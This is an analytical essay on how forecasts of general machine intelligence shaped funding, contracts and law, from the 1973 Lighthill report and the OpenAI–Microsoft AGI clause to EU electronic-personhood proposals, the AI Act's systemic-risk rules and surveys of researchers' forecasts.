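I. J. Good, like most forecasters who turn out to be wrong, suffered no consequences when 1978 passed without an intelligence explosion. But on two occasions large sums of money did depend on how near general machine intelligence was. In 1971 the main funder of British university science asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research, and he criticized the field for being far from a general-purpose thinking machine. Half a century later, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which the arrival of AGI would change what the two companies owed each other.

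### Computers as brains

By the time of the British review, the public had been hearing about thinking machines for twenty years. The popular press of the 1950s called computers "Electronic Super Brains". C. Dianne Martin, who later studied polls and newspapers from the period, found that many Americans came to see computers as intelligent, mysterious and frightening. She blamed journalists and thought computer scientists had tried to correct them.

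*Imagining the thinking machine*, a study of *Scientific American* and Britain's *New Scientist* from 1950 to 1975, disputes the second half of that account. Both magazines had many scientists and engineers as readers, and AI researchers wrote for them. A close reading of about 100 articles from each magazine found three recurring patterns in articles by both researchers and journalists.

Writers borrowed analogies from biology and psychology. In 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested that the engineers behind the great computing machines had copied their own brains without realising it. In 1971 *New Scientist* headlined a report about a robot with a sense of touch "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling". Writers also predicted that present limits would soon disappear. In 1964 one contributor was confident that within twenty years a single computer would control the traffic in the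 busier parts of cities.

The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara Falls to run it. Objections like his appeared alongside the promises from the beginning, not just after the promises failed. The study concludes that controversy helped the idea survive by drawing attention to it, much as sceptics help to sustain parapsychology.

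This conclusion is hard to test, because praise and criticism both count in its favour and the study includes no comparison with a technology that nobody argued about. It also concerns attention, not money. The Lighthill report set off a controversy that reached national television, but the field lost the confidence of its funders.

### Lighthill's three categories

The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh, one of the two main British groups, was also pressing for a DEC PDP-10, an expensive American computer that most researchers in the United States used. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill for a report. Lighthill was a Cambridge professor famous for his work on fluid dynamics and had no background in AI. He spent about two months on the report and billed for 39 days at £12.60 a day, according to his papers,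 cited in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020).

Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it the next year with comments by four academics, and the collection is now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories.

- **A, advanced automation**, aimed to replace people at specific tasks, such as reading printed characters or working out a chemical's structure from laboratory data.
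- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system**, used computers to model how brains and minds work.
- **B, building robots**, was supposed to be the bridge between A and C. By "robot" Lighthill meant any device or program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job, so a chess program counted, as did a mechanical hand that stacked blocks under the eye of a camera.

Lighthill thought categories A and C had clear aims and some respectable results, though fewer than their researchers had hoped for. He thought category B was worthwhile only if it contributed to the other two, and he judged that it had contributed little. He saw no reason to regard AI as a single field without B.

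His main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". A program with n choices at each of r steps has n^r possible paths. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (counting both sides) means considering 30^4, or 810,000, lines of play. Looking eight moves ahead means considering about 656 billion. A computer 900 times as fast could look only two moves further in the same time, so Lighthill did not expect faster hardware to make general methods workable.

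Programs got around the combinatorial explosion only when programmers supplied detailed human knowledge of the problem. The best chess programs of 1972 played like a good county club player, using a formula people had devised to judge how promising a position was. Lighthill wrote that "the intelligence contribution is human" and that the computer offered speed, reliability and obedience, while magazines at the time were crediting electronic brains.

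Lighthill took seriously the best counterexample to his argument, a program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It could discuss a table-top world of coloured blocks in ordinary English, carry out instructions to move them and ask about ambiguous ones. The program made some researchers optimistic again. Lighthill admired Winograd's thesis, but pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about blocks. He argued that a wider subject would bring back the combinatorial explosion.

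Lighthill also quoted letters from unnamed "able and respected scientists" who in 1972 still predicted an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. His list of people whose work or comments he used includes Good, who had published a similar forecast for the end of the century. Such predictions made Lighthill suspicious because earlier ones had failed. He concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

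Lighthill declined to speculate beyond 2000, and he was right on the main point up to then, since nobody had built such a program. Some of his narrower judgements no longer hold in late 2026. He called the recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach" and thought the money spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". General-purpose models now do both, and they also translate between languages, which he thought had little future. He had seen programs succeed only where people built knowledge into them, but these models acquire most of their knowledge through training. He expected AI to break up into specialities, each attached to its own application, but a single model can now do work from all of them.

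### The researchers' reply

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that B should stand for basic research. The aim of this research was to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they could be sold or found in a brain. Scientists who build robots discover problems they would miss in a tidier experiment, such as how messy the pictures from a real camera are. Sutherland also thought it irrelevant that progress had fallen short of "some of the wilder forecasts", since a handful of scientists could hardly match in 25 years what evolution had taken a million years to produce.

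Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared robots to wind tunnels. He argued that aerodynamics, not the wind tunnel, is the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds, and that the tunnel is equipment for testing aerodynamic theories. AI researchers hoped to find the equivalent of aerodynamics for intelligence. Michie also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' work without asking for their opinions, and had not asked to see the robot work when he visited Edinburgh. In the archives, Agar found a mid-1960s report for the council in which Michie himself had, ironically, drawn the field as two large areas joined by a bridge, which he marked with a question mark.

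The argument reached television in June 1973, when the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London. The programme's listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, mentioned the earlier promise that robots would compete with human beings by 2000 and raised the question of whether such dreams were fading. The *BBC TV* page of AIAI, University of Edinburgh, lists Lighthill's three opponents as Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory, and John McCarthy of Stanford University, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". The title suited Lighthill because it made his opponents defend the general-purpose robot.

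McCarthy's notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), begin by defining AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms, apart from their applications and from how people or animals realise them. He complained that Lighthill had not recognised this view of the field, even to refute it. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), he added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work was finding ways to reduce it.

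McCarthy also conceded that AI research had faults. Researchers who invented general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with dates, and he wished they would express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He thought much AI work suffered from "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and reports it without explaining how it was possible. He had bet £250 that chess programs would play much better by 1978, and lost.

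Both sides agreed that general machine intelligence was a long way off, but they disagreed about whether that mattered to a funding body. Sutherland and McCarthy had the better argument on this point, since basic research can be worth funding when its ultimate goal is distant. However, the field had advertised that goal for twenty years, so its members were in a weak position to object when an outsider judged them by it.

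### How far Lighthill caused the cuts

Lighthill predicted in his published survey that work in category B would lose prestige and then funding, but he did not ask for any particular cut. The survey contains no costed recommendations and omits all his specific comments on British research.

An overview accompanying the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI, lasting almost a decade, among British academics and at the council. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme came only in September 1982, at a meeting that led to AI's share of the Alvey programme, a government-backed effort in advanced computing. Histories of AI often treat Lighthill's report as a main cause of this first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dry up.

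However, Agar found in the archives that the council had steered Lighthill before he began, although it presented his report as independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) connects this steering with worries about cost. Lighthill had also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he would probably have been unenthusiastic about category B even if nobody had promised a thinking machine.

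Edinburgh's AI researchers had a lot of publicity and little teaching to do, which annoyed other departments, and they did not get on with one another. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh, because the university reorganised the work and Michie "moved to the sidelines". His recollection, ten years later, is self-serving, but it fits the evidence that the dispute was partly about one laboratory and its director.

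Sutherland defended the field but advised against spending a sum like £1 million immediately, because he thought there were too few good people to use it. He also thought much British work was about seven years behind the American laboratories. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, thought it would be disastrous either to cut off AI's funding or to give the field "privileged access to the money tap", because the label "AI" covered too many different things.

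Some evidence points the other way. A panel of computer professionals had recently advised the same council to give machine intelligence special encouragement, so the council could have justified spending more if it had wanted to. Researchers abroad also thought the outcome was still open. Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten other Americans wrote to Flowers in May 1973, and Agar lists another protest from the same institute in June.

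Lighthill probably gave doubters at the council an argument and a famous name, which made a retreat easier and probably longer. The case would be much stronger if committee minutes showed that the council cited him when it turned down particular grants. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, explains the change more broadly, arguing that academic rivalry, politics and international competition gradually turned AI from a scientific vision into a set of practical tools. Investors wanted industrial or military benefits and had little interest in artificial brains. Galanos also objects to the "AI winter" metaphor because it suggests a natural cycle and hides the applications that kept developing while confidence was low.

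### A contract that stopped at AGI

OpenAI made general machine intelligence part of its founding purpose. Its 2018 charter commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns ability and leaves out Searle's question of whether a machine has a mind. It doesn't specify a test, which jobs count, or how much better than people the systems must be.

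That vagueness began to matter commercially in 2019, when OpenAI, which had started as a non-profit, took its first billion dollars from Microsoft. Microsoft received rights only to the technology OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI presented the arrangement as a safeguard, because no investor would have a claim on the most powerful technology it might build.

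The contract also let OpenAI end much of Microsoft's benefit. If OpenAI's board declared AGI, the company could keep its best systems from Microsoft and sell them on new terms. Microsoft stood to gain most if OpenAI's systems became extremely capable and the board made no such declaration. Microsoft's stake was large. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) puts the partnership it announced in January 2023 at $10 billion. OpenAI also had reasons for restraint, since it depended on Microsoft for computing power and a contested declaration would probably have ended in court. Even so, the possibility of a declaration gave OpenAI leverage in negotiations.

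In December 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial threshold for AGI. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, they would treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems had generated at least $100 billion in profits. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could no longer end the arrangement because of an impressive demonstration, and OpenAI was then losing billions of dollars a year.

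A profit threshold is a very odd definition of AGI, though, because profit depends on prices, rivals and the cost of chips as well as on what a machine can do. A company with a monopoly on a fairly ordinary product might meet the threshold, and a company that built a machine able to do every job would miss it if it sold the machine's services at cost. The threshold makes more sense as a way of deciding when an investor has had its return, although the companies used the name of a scientific goal for it.

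On 28 October 2025, as OpenAI reorganised its business, the two companies announced new terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement named no members and set no criteria. The new terms also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run until 2032 and include systems built after AGI. If the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

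The panel formally existed for about six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment, under which it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause was gone.

| Terms | Who could declare AGI | What a declaration would change |
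|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board, reportedly subject later to a profit threshold | Microsoft would have no rights to the AGI itself |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Revenue payments and Microsoft's access to research methods would end |
| From April 2026 | Nobody needs to | Neither the revenue payments nor the licence to models and products |

Both companies gained from giving up the clause. OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider, and its payments to Microsoft were capped. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence, but it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue and could count on OpenAI's payments regardless of technical progress. It also remained a major shareholder, so it would still profit if AGI made OpenAI rich.

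OpenAI said it made the change for simplicity and predictability. Both companies may have thought AGI was close enough to make the clause dangerous, or they may have thought the term was too vague for lawyers to rely on. The published terms fit either explanation. The history is unusually good evidence that the idea of AGI made a difference, because for about seven years it determined who would own what, but it is much weaker evidence about how near AGI was.

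### Does expecting AGI bring it closer?

Belsunces Gonçalves proposes the term "deep hype" for promises, like those around AGI, to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Because the time is undefined, hardly anyone can check such a promise in the present, and investors have no obvious moment to give up. Ordinary hype, by contrast, concerns a product or a breakthrough and fades when the product disappoints. Nobody has settled what AGI is, what it will be for, when it will come or how it will make money, so very different investors can each find a version to believe in.

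The argument is that company leaders present AGI as nearly here, investors supply money, and the money pays for larger models. The models' visible successes, most importantly ChatGPT, then make the next promise more credible. In 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, in what Belsunces Gonçalves describes as the largest funding round ever for a private technology start-up. This loop of promises and investment would make the forecast of AGI a performative expectation, as Moore's law may have been.

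There is good evidence that money improves AI systems. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power, all of which cost money, and later models followed the same pattern. It is much less certain that investors supply the money because they expect AGI. By 2025 OpenAI also had a popular product and fast-growing sales, and an investor might have bought shares for those reasons without taking talk of AGI seriously.

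Belsunces Gonçalves relies on public statements by company leaders, which show what investors heard but not why they invested. The analysis also assumes that AGI "is not technically feasible". Money raised on the promise of AGI rests on a fiction if that is true, but the same behaviour could be a reasonable response to good evidence if AGI is possible. The general-purpose agents of late 2026 are far closer to the charter's definition than the premise allows, though people still dispute whether they meet it.

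Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019, and many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds. They also feared that hype would harm their research by leading people to expect too much, as had happened to their predecessors in 1973.

Lighthill's case is a rough test of the same loop in reverse, in which a pessimist might cut a field's money and so prevent the progress that would have proved him wrong. But Lighthill's forecast was about the whole world, and Michie put the American effort at no less than twenty times the British one, so the council could not have determined whether anyone would build a general-purpose program by 2000. Funding driven by enthusiasm did not bring success either. In the 1980s Japan began a ten-year programme to build intelligent machines, and the United States and Britain started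 their own in response, but *Imagining the thinking machine* records that all of them failed. Investment makes success more likely only when researchers have a method that improves with more money, which they seem to have lacked in the 1980s and to have had by 2020.

Several kinds of evidence would show whether expectations of AGI now affect investment independently of companies' existing products. The most direct would be investors' internal valuations, if they separated the value assigned to the chance of AGI from the value of a company's ordinary products. Researchers could also test whether companies that promise AGI raise more money on better terms than others with similar sales and technology. They could also study how investors respond when a prominent forecaster changes a predicted date for AGI while the products on sale stay the same.

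The end of the AGI clause is also a partial test of whether OpenAI's funding depends on the prospect of AGI. If Microsoft and other investors keep funding the company as heavily now that the revenue payments no longer depend on AGI, the clause was not what kept them investing. But they might still hold their shares because they expect AGI, so only their reasons for holding them could settle the question.

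## Electronic persons and the EU AI Act

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament raised the idea of making robots themselves liable for the damage they cause. It did so in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose new legislation. The resolution had no legal force of its own, because Parliament can ask the Commission for a law but cannot propose one.

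### From Frankenstein to paragraph 59

The first recital (an introductory background clause) of Parliament's text traces people's fantasies about intelligent machines from Frankenstein's monster and the myth of Pygmalion to Prague's Golem, a clay servant of Jewish legend, and the Czech writer Karel Čapek's robots. The second describes humankind as "on the threshold of an era" of sophisticated robots and androids. Another notes that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a commentary for lawyers, joked that it was hard to tell whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century had inspired the legislator.

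The proposals themselves were more practical. Parliament wanted a register of advanced robots, a code of conduct for engineers and clear rules on liability. None of its options on liability depended on machines becoming cleverer than people. It also specified that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics must apply to designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

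Paragraph 59 lists six options for the Commission to study, most of them about insurance and compensation funds. The sixth is for the law to eventually recognise at least the most advanced autonomous robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament also wrote that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. The annex, which sets out what the new law should contain, recommends compulsory insurance backed by a fund, and its passage on liability does not mention electronic persons.

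### Who pays when nobody is at fault

Parliament feared that existing law would leave some victims with nobody to sue. Under the EU's product liability directive of 1985, an injured person had to prove that a defect in the product had caused the damage. A robot that learns from its surroundings might cause harm that nobody foresaw, even if it left the factory without a defect and its owner used it properly. This is the legal counterpart of Andreas Matthias's "responsibility gap". Parliament expected this gap to widen as robots became more autonomous.

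The New Technologies Formation, an expert group that advised the Commission in 2019, gave the example of a hospital whose surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction that was not present on delivery. Because the hospital took every precaution, the patient may receive no compensation. The hospital would have had to pay if a doctor it employed had made a comparable mistake.

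If a robot were an electronic person, a patient it injured could sue it, but the robot would have no money unless people gave it some. Supporters of the idea suggested compulsory insurance, paid for from the robot's earnings. But if the manufacturer or owner has to insure the robot anyway, the patient could claim on that policy without the robot becoming a person. If nobody has to insure it, the patient may win the case and collect nothing. Personhood alone would therefore do little for victims, and its main effect could be to limit the liability of manufacturers and owners.

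It was also unclear which robots would qualify. Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out independently of external control or influence, and added that this was purely technological. This definition avoids the confusion with free will that Johnson and Verdicchio complained about, but it is still hard to apply. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) points out that even the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by a few simple rules, could count as making decisions. The definition also requires independence from outside influence, which no robot has if somebody had to build it.

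### The company analogy and the 2018 letter

Supporters compared electronic persons with companies, which can sign contracts and be sued although nobody thinks they have feelings. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) traces this kind of legal personhood to the thirteenth century, when Pope Innocent IV granted it to monasteries. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, wanted a similar status for robots and said it would not mean that a robot was self-conscious or could marry another robot. The proposal therefore did not require strong AI in Searle's sense.

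Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, organised an open letter to the Commission against electronic personhood. In her call for signatures in *AI and Robotics*, Nevejans (2018) described the letter as written "on the model of Elon Musk's". Delcker counted 156 signatories from 14 countries in April 2018, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. By June there were 257.

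The signatories argued that Parliament's view of robots was "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements" (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). They thought Parliament had overestimated even the most advanced robots. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes their complaint that Parliament had "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how far they teach themselves. If real robots were simpler than Parliament imagined, Parliament was wrong to assume that courts could not hold a human liable.

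One signatory, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, blamed publicity stunts such as Sophia, a humanoid robot that had received Saudi citizenship and opened the Munich Security Conference. He thought lawmakers believed what they saw because they were not engineers. This is a plausible explanation of how politicians get an exaggerated idea of AI, but Sharkey offered no evidence that Sophia had influenced the resolution.

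The letter also contained a legal argument, which Gizmodo quotes. According to this argument, a robot with the status of a natural person would have rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with human rights. Nor could it have the status of a company, because a company has people who represent and direct it. Parliament had not proposed making robots natural persons, so the objection about companies is the stronger one. Courts can sometimes hold a company's directors to account for their decisions. If someone similarly directed a robot, the law could make that person liable and would not need to create an electronic person.

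Nevejans's main practical objection was that personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, a long-standing opponent of robot personhood, argues in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026) that anything people can manufacture and quickly copy would, if given responsibility, become "just a vector of power for capital". A firm might, for instance, assign each of its riskiest machines to a separate electronic person with hardly any money and let it go bankrupt after an accident. Another option in paragraph 59, which attracted far less attention than electronic personhood, could also have protected manufacturers by limiting their liability if they paid into a compensation fund.

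Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member of Parliament who had drafted the resolution, replied that the experts had read only part of it. In *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, Hansens reports that she pointed out that Parliament had asked the Commission only to study the consequences of a legal status. She herself preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. She told Delcker that she had mainly wanted to start a public debate, and that Parliament might well conclude that electronic personality was a bad idea. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) likewise describes the proposal as a way to approach the question of liability.

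Her account of the text is accurate, and the letter's charge of overvaluation is much less convincing now. In 2018 an AI system that played Go could do little else, but the agents of late 2026 do many kinds of work and sometimes behave in ways their makers did not foresee. Parliament had asked for rules on developments foreseeable within ten to fifteen years, and that request no longer looks fanciful. The case against electronic persons still holds, because people and companies remain the ones who can pay for harm and prevent it, even as machines become more capable.

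### What replaced electronic persons

On 25 April 2018, two weeks after news of the letter broke, the Commission published an AI strategy that did not take up electronic personhood. The letter may have contributed to that omission, but there is no sign that the Commission had been about to adopt the idea. Its expert group rejected it the next year. CR-online's *Expert Group on Liability + New Techn., Dec 2019* (2019) summarises the group's reason as being that existing people or bodies can and should be held responsible for the harm. Inside Privacy's *Commission Expert Group Report on Liability for Emerging Digital Technologies* also reports the practical difficulty that a robot would need its own funds.

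Some lawyers thought this went too far. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a critical assessment of that report, objects to the "radical exclusion" of electronic personhood as a way to handle liability. The best argument for keeping the option open is that legal personality is a technical device. Lawyers could use it for a narrow class of machines, where it simplified claims, without implying anything about minds or moral worth. Supporters would still have to show that electronic personhood did something insurance could not.

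The European Parliament changed its position in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). It described harm involving AI as nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, and concluded that AI did not need legal personality. It still accepted that tracing a harmful action to a particular human decision might be impossible, so it proposed making the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable, as the law already does with car owners.

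The European Parliament called these people operators. A "frontend" operator has some control over the risk from using the system and benefits from its use, as a hospital does with a surgical robot. A "backend" operator continuously provides data and support and defines how the technology works. If a system had several operators, a victim could claim the full amount from any of them, and the operators could then divide it among themselves. Operators of high-risk autonomous systems would have to pay even if they had done nothing wrong. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

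The two resolutions address much the same gap but differ over who acts. The 2017 resolution described robots as making "quasi-independent" decisions for which they might one day be held liable, whereas the 2020 resolution treated AI systems as a source of risk that people controlled and profited from. Parliament thus corrected the sociotechnical blindness that Johnson and Verdicchio described, without claiming that the machines were predictable.

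Only part of this programme became law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that somebody's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised product liability directive passed in 2024 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, and they can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive considerably narrows the liability gap of 2017, though a user's or operator's liability for fault still depends largely on national law.

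Some American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also denies personhood to bodies of water, plants and the weather. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or running companies. The bill would thus settle by statute Searle's question of whether a machine can have a mind. Lawmakers don't need to settle that question to keep manufacturers liable, because legal personhood doesn't depend on having a mind. Companies, for example, are legal persons without minds. *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (2025) notes that even the most advanced AI is still legally a thing.

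### Four countries and one inevitable future

Parliament's picture of humankind on a threshold was typical of official writing about AI at the time. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared 14 documents from the United States, China, France and Germany, including strategies, a presidential speech and a summit report. They read the documents closely for recurring themes, then looked at how each government combined these into a story about the future. Because they were studying sociotechnical imaginaries, they paid more attention to the arguments than to the details of budgets and regulations.

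All four governments presented AI as an inevitable and hugely disruptive development. China's 2017 plan predicted that AI would profoundly change human society and the world. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, insisted that the revolution was happening now and not in 50 or 60 years. Officials also argued that other countries were investing, so any country that hesitated would lose prosperity or security. A German strategy paper summarized this as "the fast beat the slow".

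The same governments that described AI as unstoppable also offered to steer it. Bareis and Katzenbach consider this inconsistent but politically useful, because an unstoppable change with an uncertain result creates a demand for leadership. The two positions are not entirely inconsistent, since a government can reasonably believe that AI will arrive whatever it does and that its laws will still affect who benefits. The problem comes when officials use AI's inevitability to avoid arguing for a particular investment or use of it.

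The countries had different goals for AI. Germany emphasised manufacturing, under the label "AI made in Germany", along with self-determination and social participation. France presented AI as a humanist project that would improve medicine and transport without becoming an instrument of control. The Trump administration promised to empower American workers by removing barriers to industry. China's plan included systems that would monitor public safety, detect changes in group psychology and help to maintain "social stability".

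Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions help bring about the futures they describe, because governments back them with money and institutions and then come under pressure to deliver. Their evidence that the countries share a story is stronger than their evidence that it has this effect. They did not track what the spending achieved or compare the AI strategies with strategies for another technology, and governments may describe every technology they want to fund as inevitable. The documents also come from four leading countries with an interest in promoting their industries.

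The passages they quote about inevitability do not depend on AGI either, since electricity was also unstoppable and disruptive but not intelligent. Officials can describe AI as beyond human choice without claiming that it has a mind, so an account of how these ideas influence policy has to treat inevitability and strong AI as separate claims.

### Framing and rules

Bory and colleagues, including Katzenbach, extend this argument, finding that policy documents use strong AI narratives in their framing and weak AI narratives in their rules. One of their examples of strong framing is a 2021 draft report by a European Parliament committee, which suggested thinking of AI as the fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. The 2017 resolution fits this pattern well, since its first recital mentions the Golem and its annex covers compulsory insurance.

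Their main example of weak detail is the EU's AI Act of 2024, where they see no clear reference to strong AI among the risks identified. They are right about the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Lawmakers listed eight areas of use, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and border control. Even a very simple program that sorts job applications is on the list, because it can unfairly deny people work.

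But the Act has a second set of rules, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include these rules, and lawmakers added them during negotiations that continued after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They apply to models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Bory and colleagues, by contrast, hold that all existing AI is domain-specific.

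| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What brings them under the rules | Mainly their use, for example in recruitment or border control | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above a threshold of training computation |
| Harms in view | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Harm to public health, security or society that can spread at scale |
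| Main duties | Risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight | Model testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Starting date in the 2024 Act | August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products | August 2025 |

The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, over a model's entire training. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach it in about twelve days. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below it. Like Kurzweil, the lawmakers used computation as a stand-in for ability, but they had a better reason, because training computation had become a fair predictor of what a model could do. It predicts ability less well as developers find ways to get more ability from less training.

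Recital 110 describes the risks lawmakers had in mind, including disinformation, discrimination, cyberattacks and help with making weapons. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and models that copy themselves or train other models. Good and Vinge would have recognised these concerns, though the recital does not predict superintelligence or attribute desires to machines.

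The Act obliges developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the recital guides how regulators read that duty. A defender of Bory and colleagues could reply that a recital is only framing, because the binding definition of systemic risk refers only to serious effects on health, safety, rights and society, and doesn't mention control or self-replication. But in July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply, and it makes a worry from the strong AI narrative part of their compliance work. Signatories must assess the risk of "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

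Weapons policy offers an even clearer exception. *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (Bareis, 2025) quotes a definition that Germany submitted to United Nations talks in 2018, under which a weapon had to be able to "develop self-awareness" to count as autonomous. This requirement was strong AI in Searle's sense, or something very close to it. A treaty banning autonomous weapons under that definition would not have covered any weapon that existed at the time.

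The pattern that Bory and colleagues describe is therefore common but not universal. The AI Act also shows why their two categories are hard to keep apart. Engineers can test whether a particular model can copy itself to another computer. Strong AI narratives may have put this question on the agenda, but testing it does not require believing that the model wants to survive.

### The timetable and a forecast for 2026

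The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, with the Commission's powers to enforce them due to begin a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for those in regulated products.

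Nine days before that proposal, 73 scientists asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw her forecast, made in a budget speech that May, that AI would approach human reasoning as early as 2026. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that they objected to her reliance on technology executives' promotional claims. They feared that such hype would lead to harmful policy changes, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Like the 2018 signatories, they accused European politicians of treating exaggerated claims as fact.

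Von der Leyen's forecast looks much better now than it did to the scientists, since general-purpose models were proving new theorems by the end of 2026. The scientists still had a point about her evidence, because executives who are raising money have an interest in sounding optimistic. They also feared harmful changes, but the Commission justified the delay mainly by saying that technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. That reason does not depend on how close AI is to human reasoning, and the nine days between the letter and the proposal are not evidence that her forecast caused the delay.

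## Surveys that ask when AI will match humans

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers' forecasts. In October 2023 the team emailed people who had published the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those reached. Their combined answers put the chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 at 50%. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

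A worker who was 20 at the time of the survey would be 44 in 2047 and 113 in 2116. A government would plan its schools or pensions very differently depending on which date it expected.

### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore cases such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. Neither definition requires machines to have minds, so both describe strong AI in Kurzweil's sense, not Searle's.

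The survey's forecast for the full automation of occupations was 69 years later than its forecast for high-level machine intelligence, though full automation should arrive no later. Occupations consist of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left over. Full automation should perhaps even come a little earlier, because some tasks may not be part of anyone's job.

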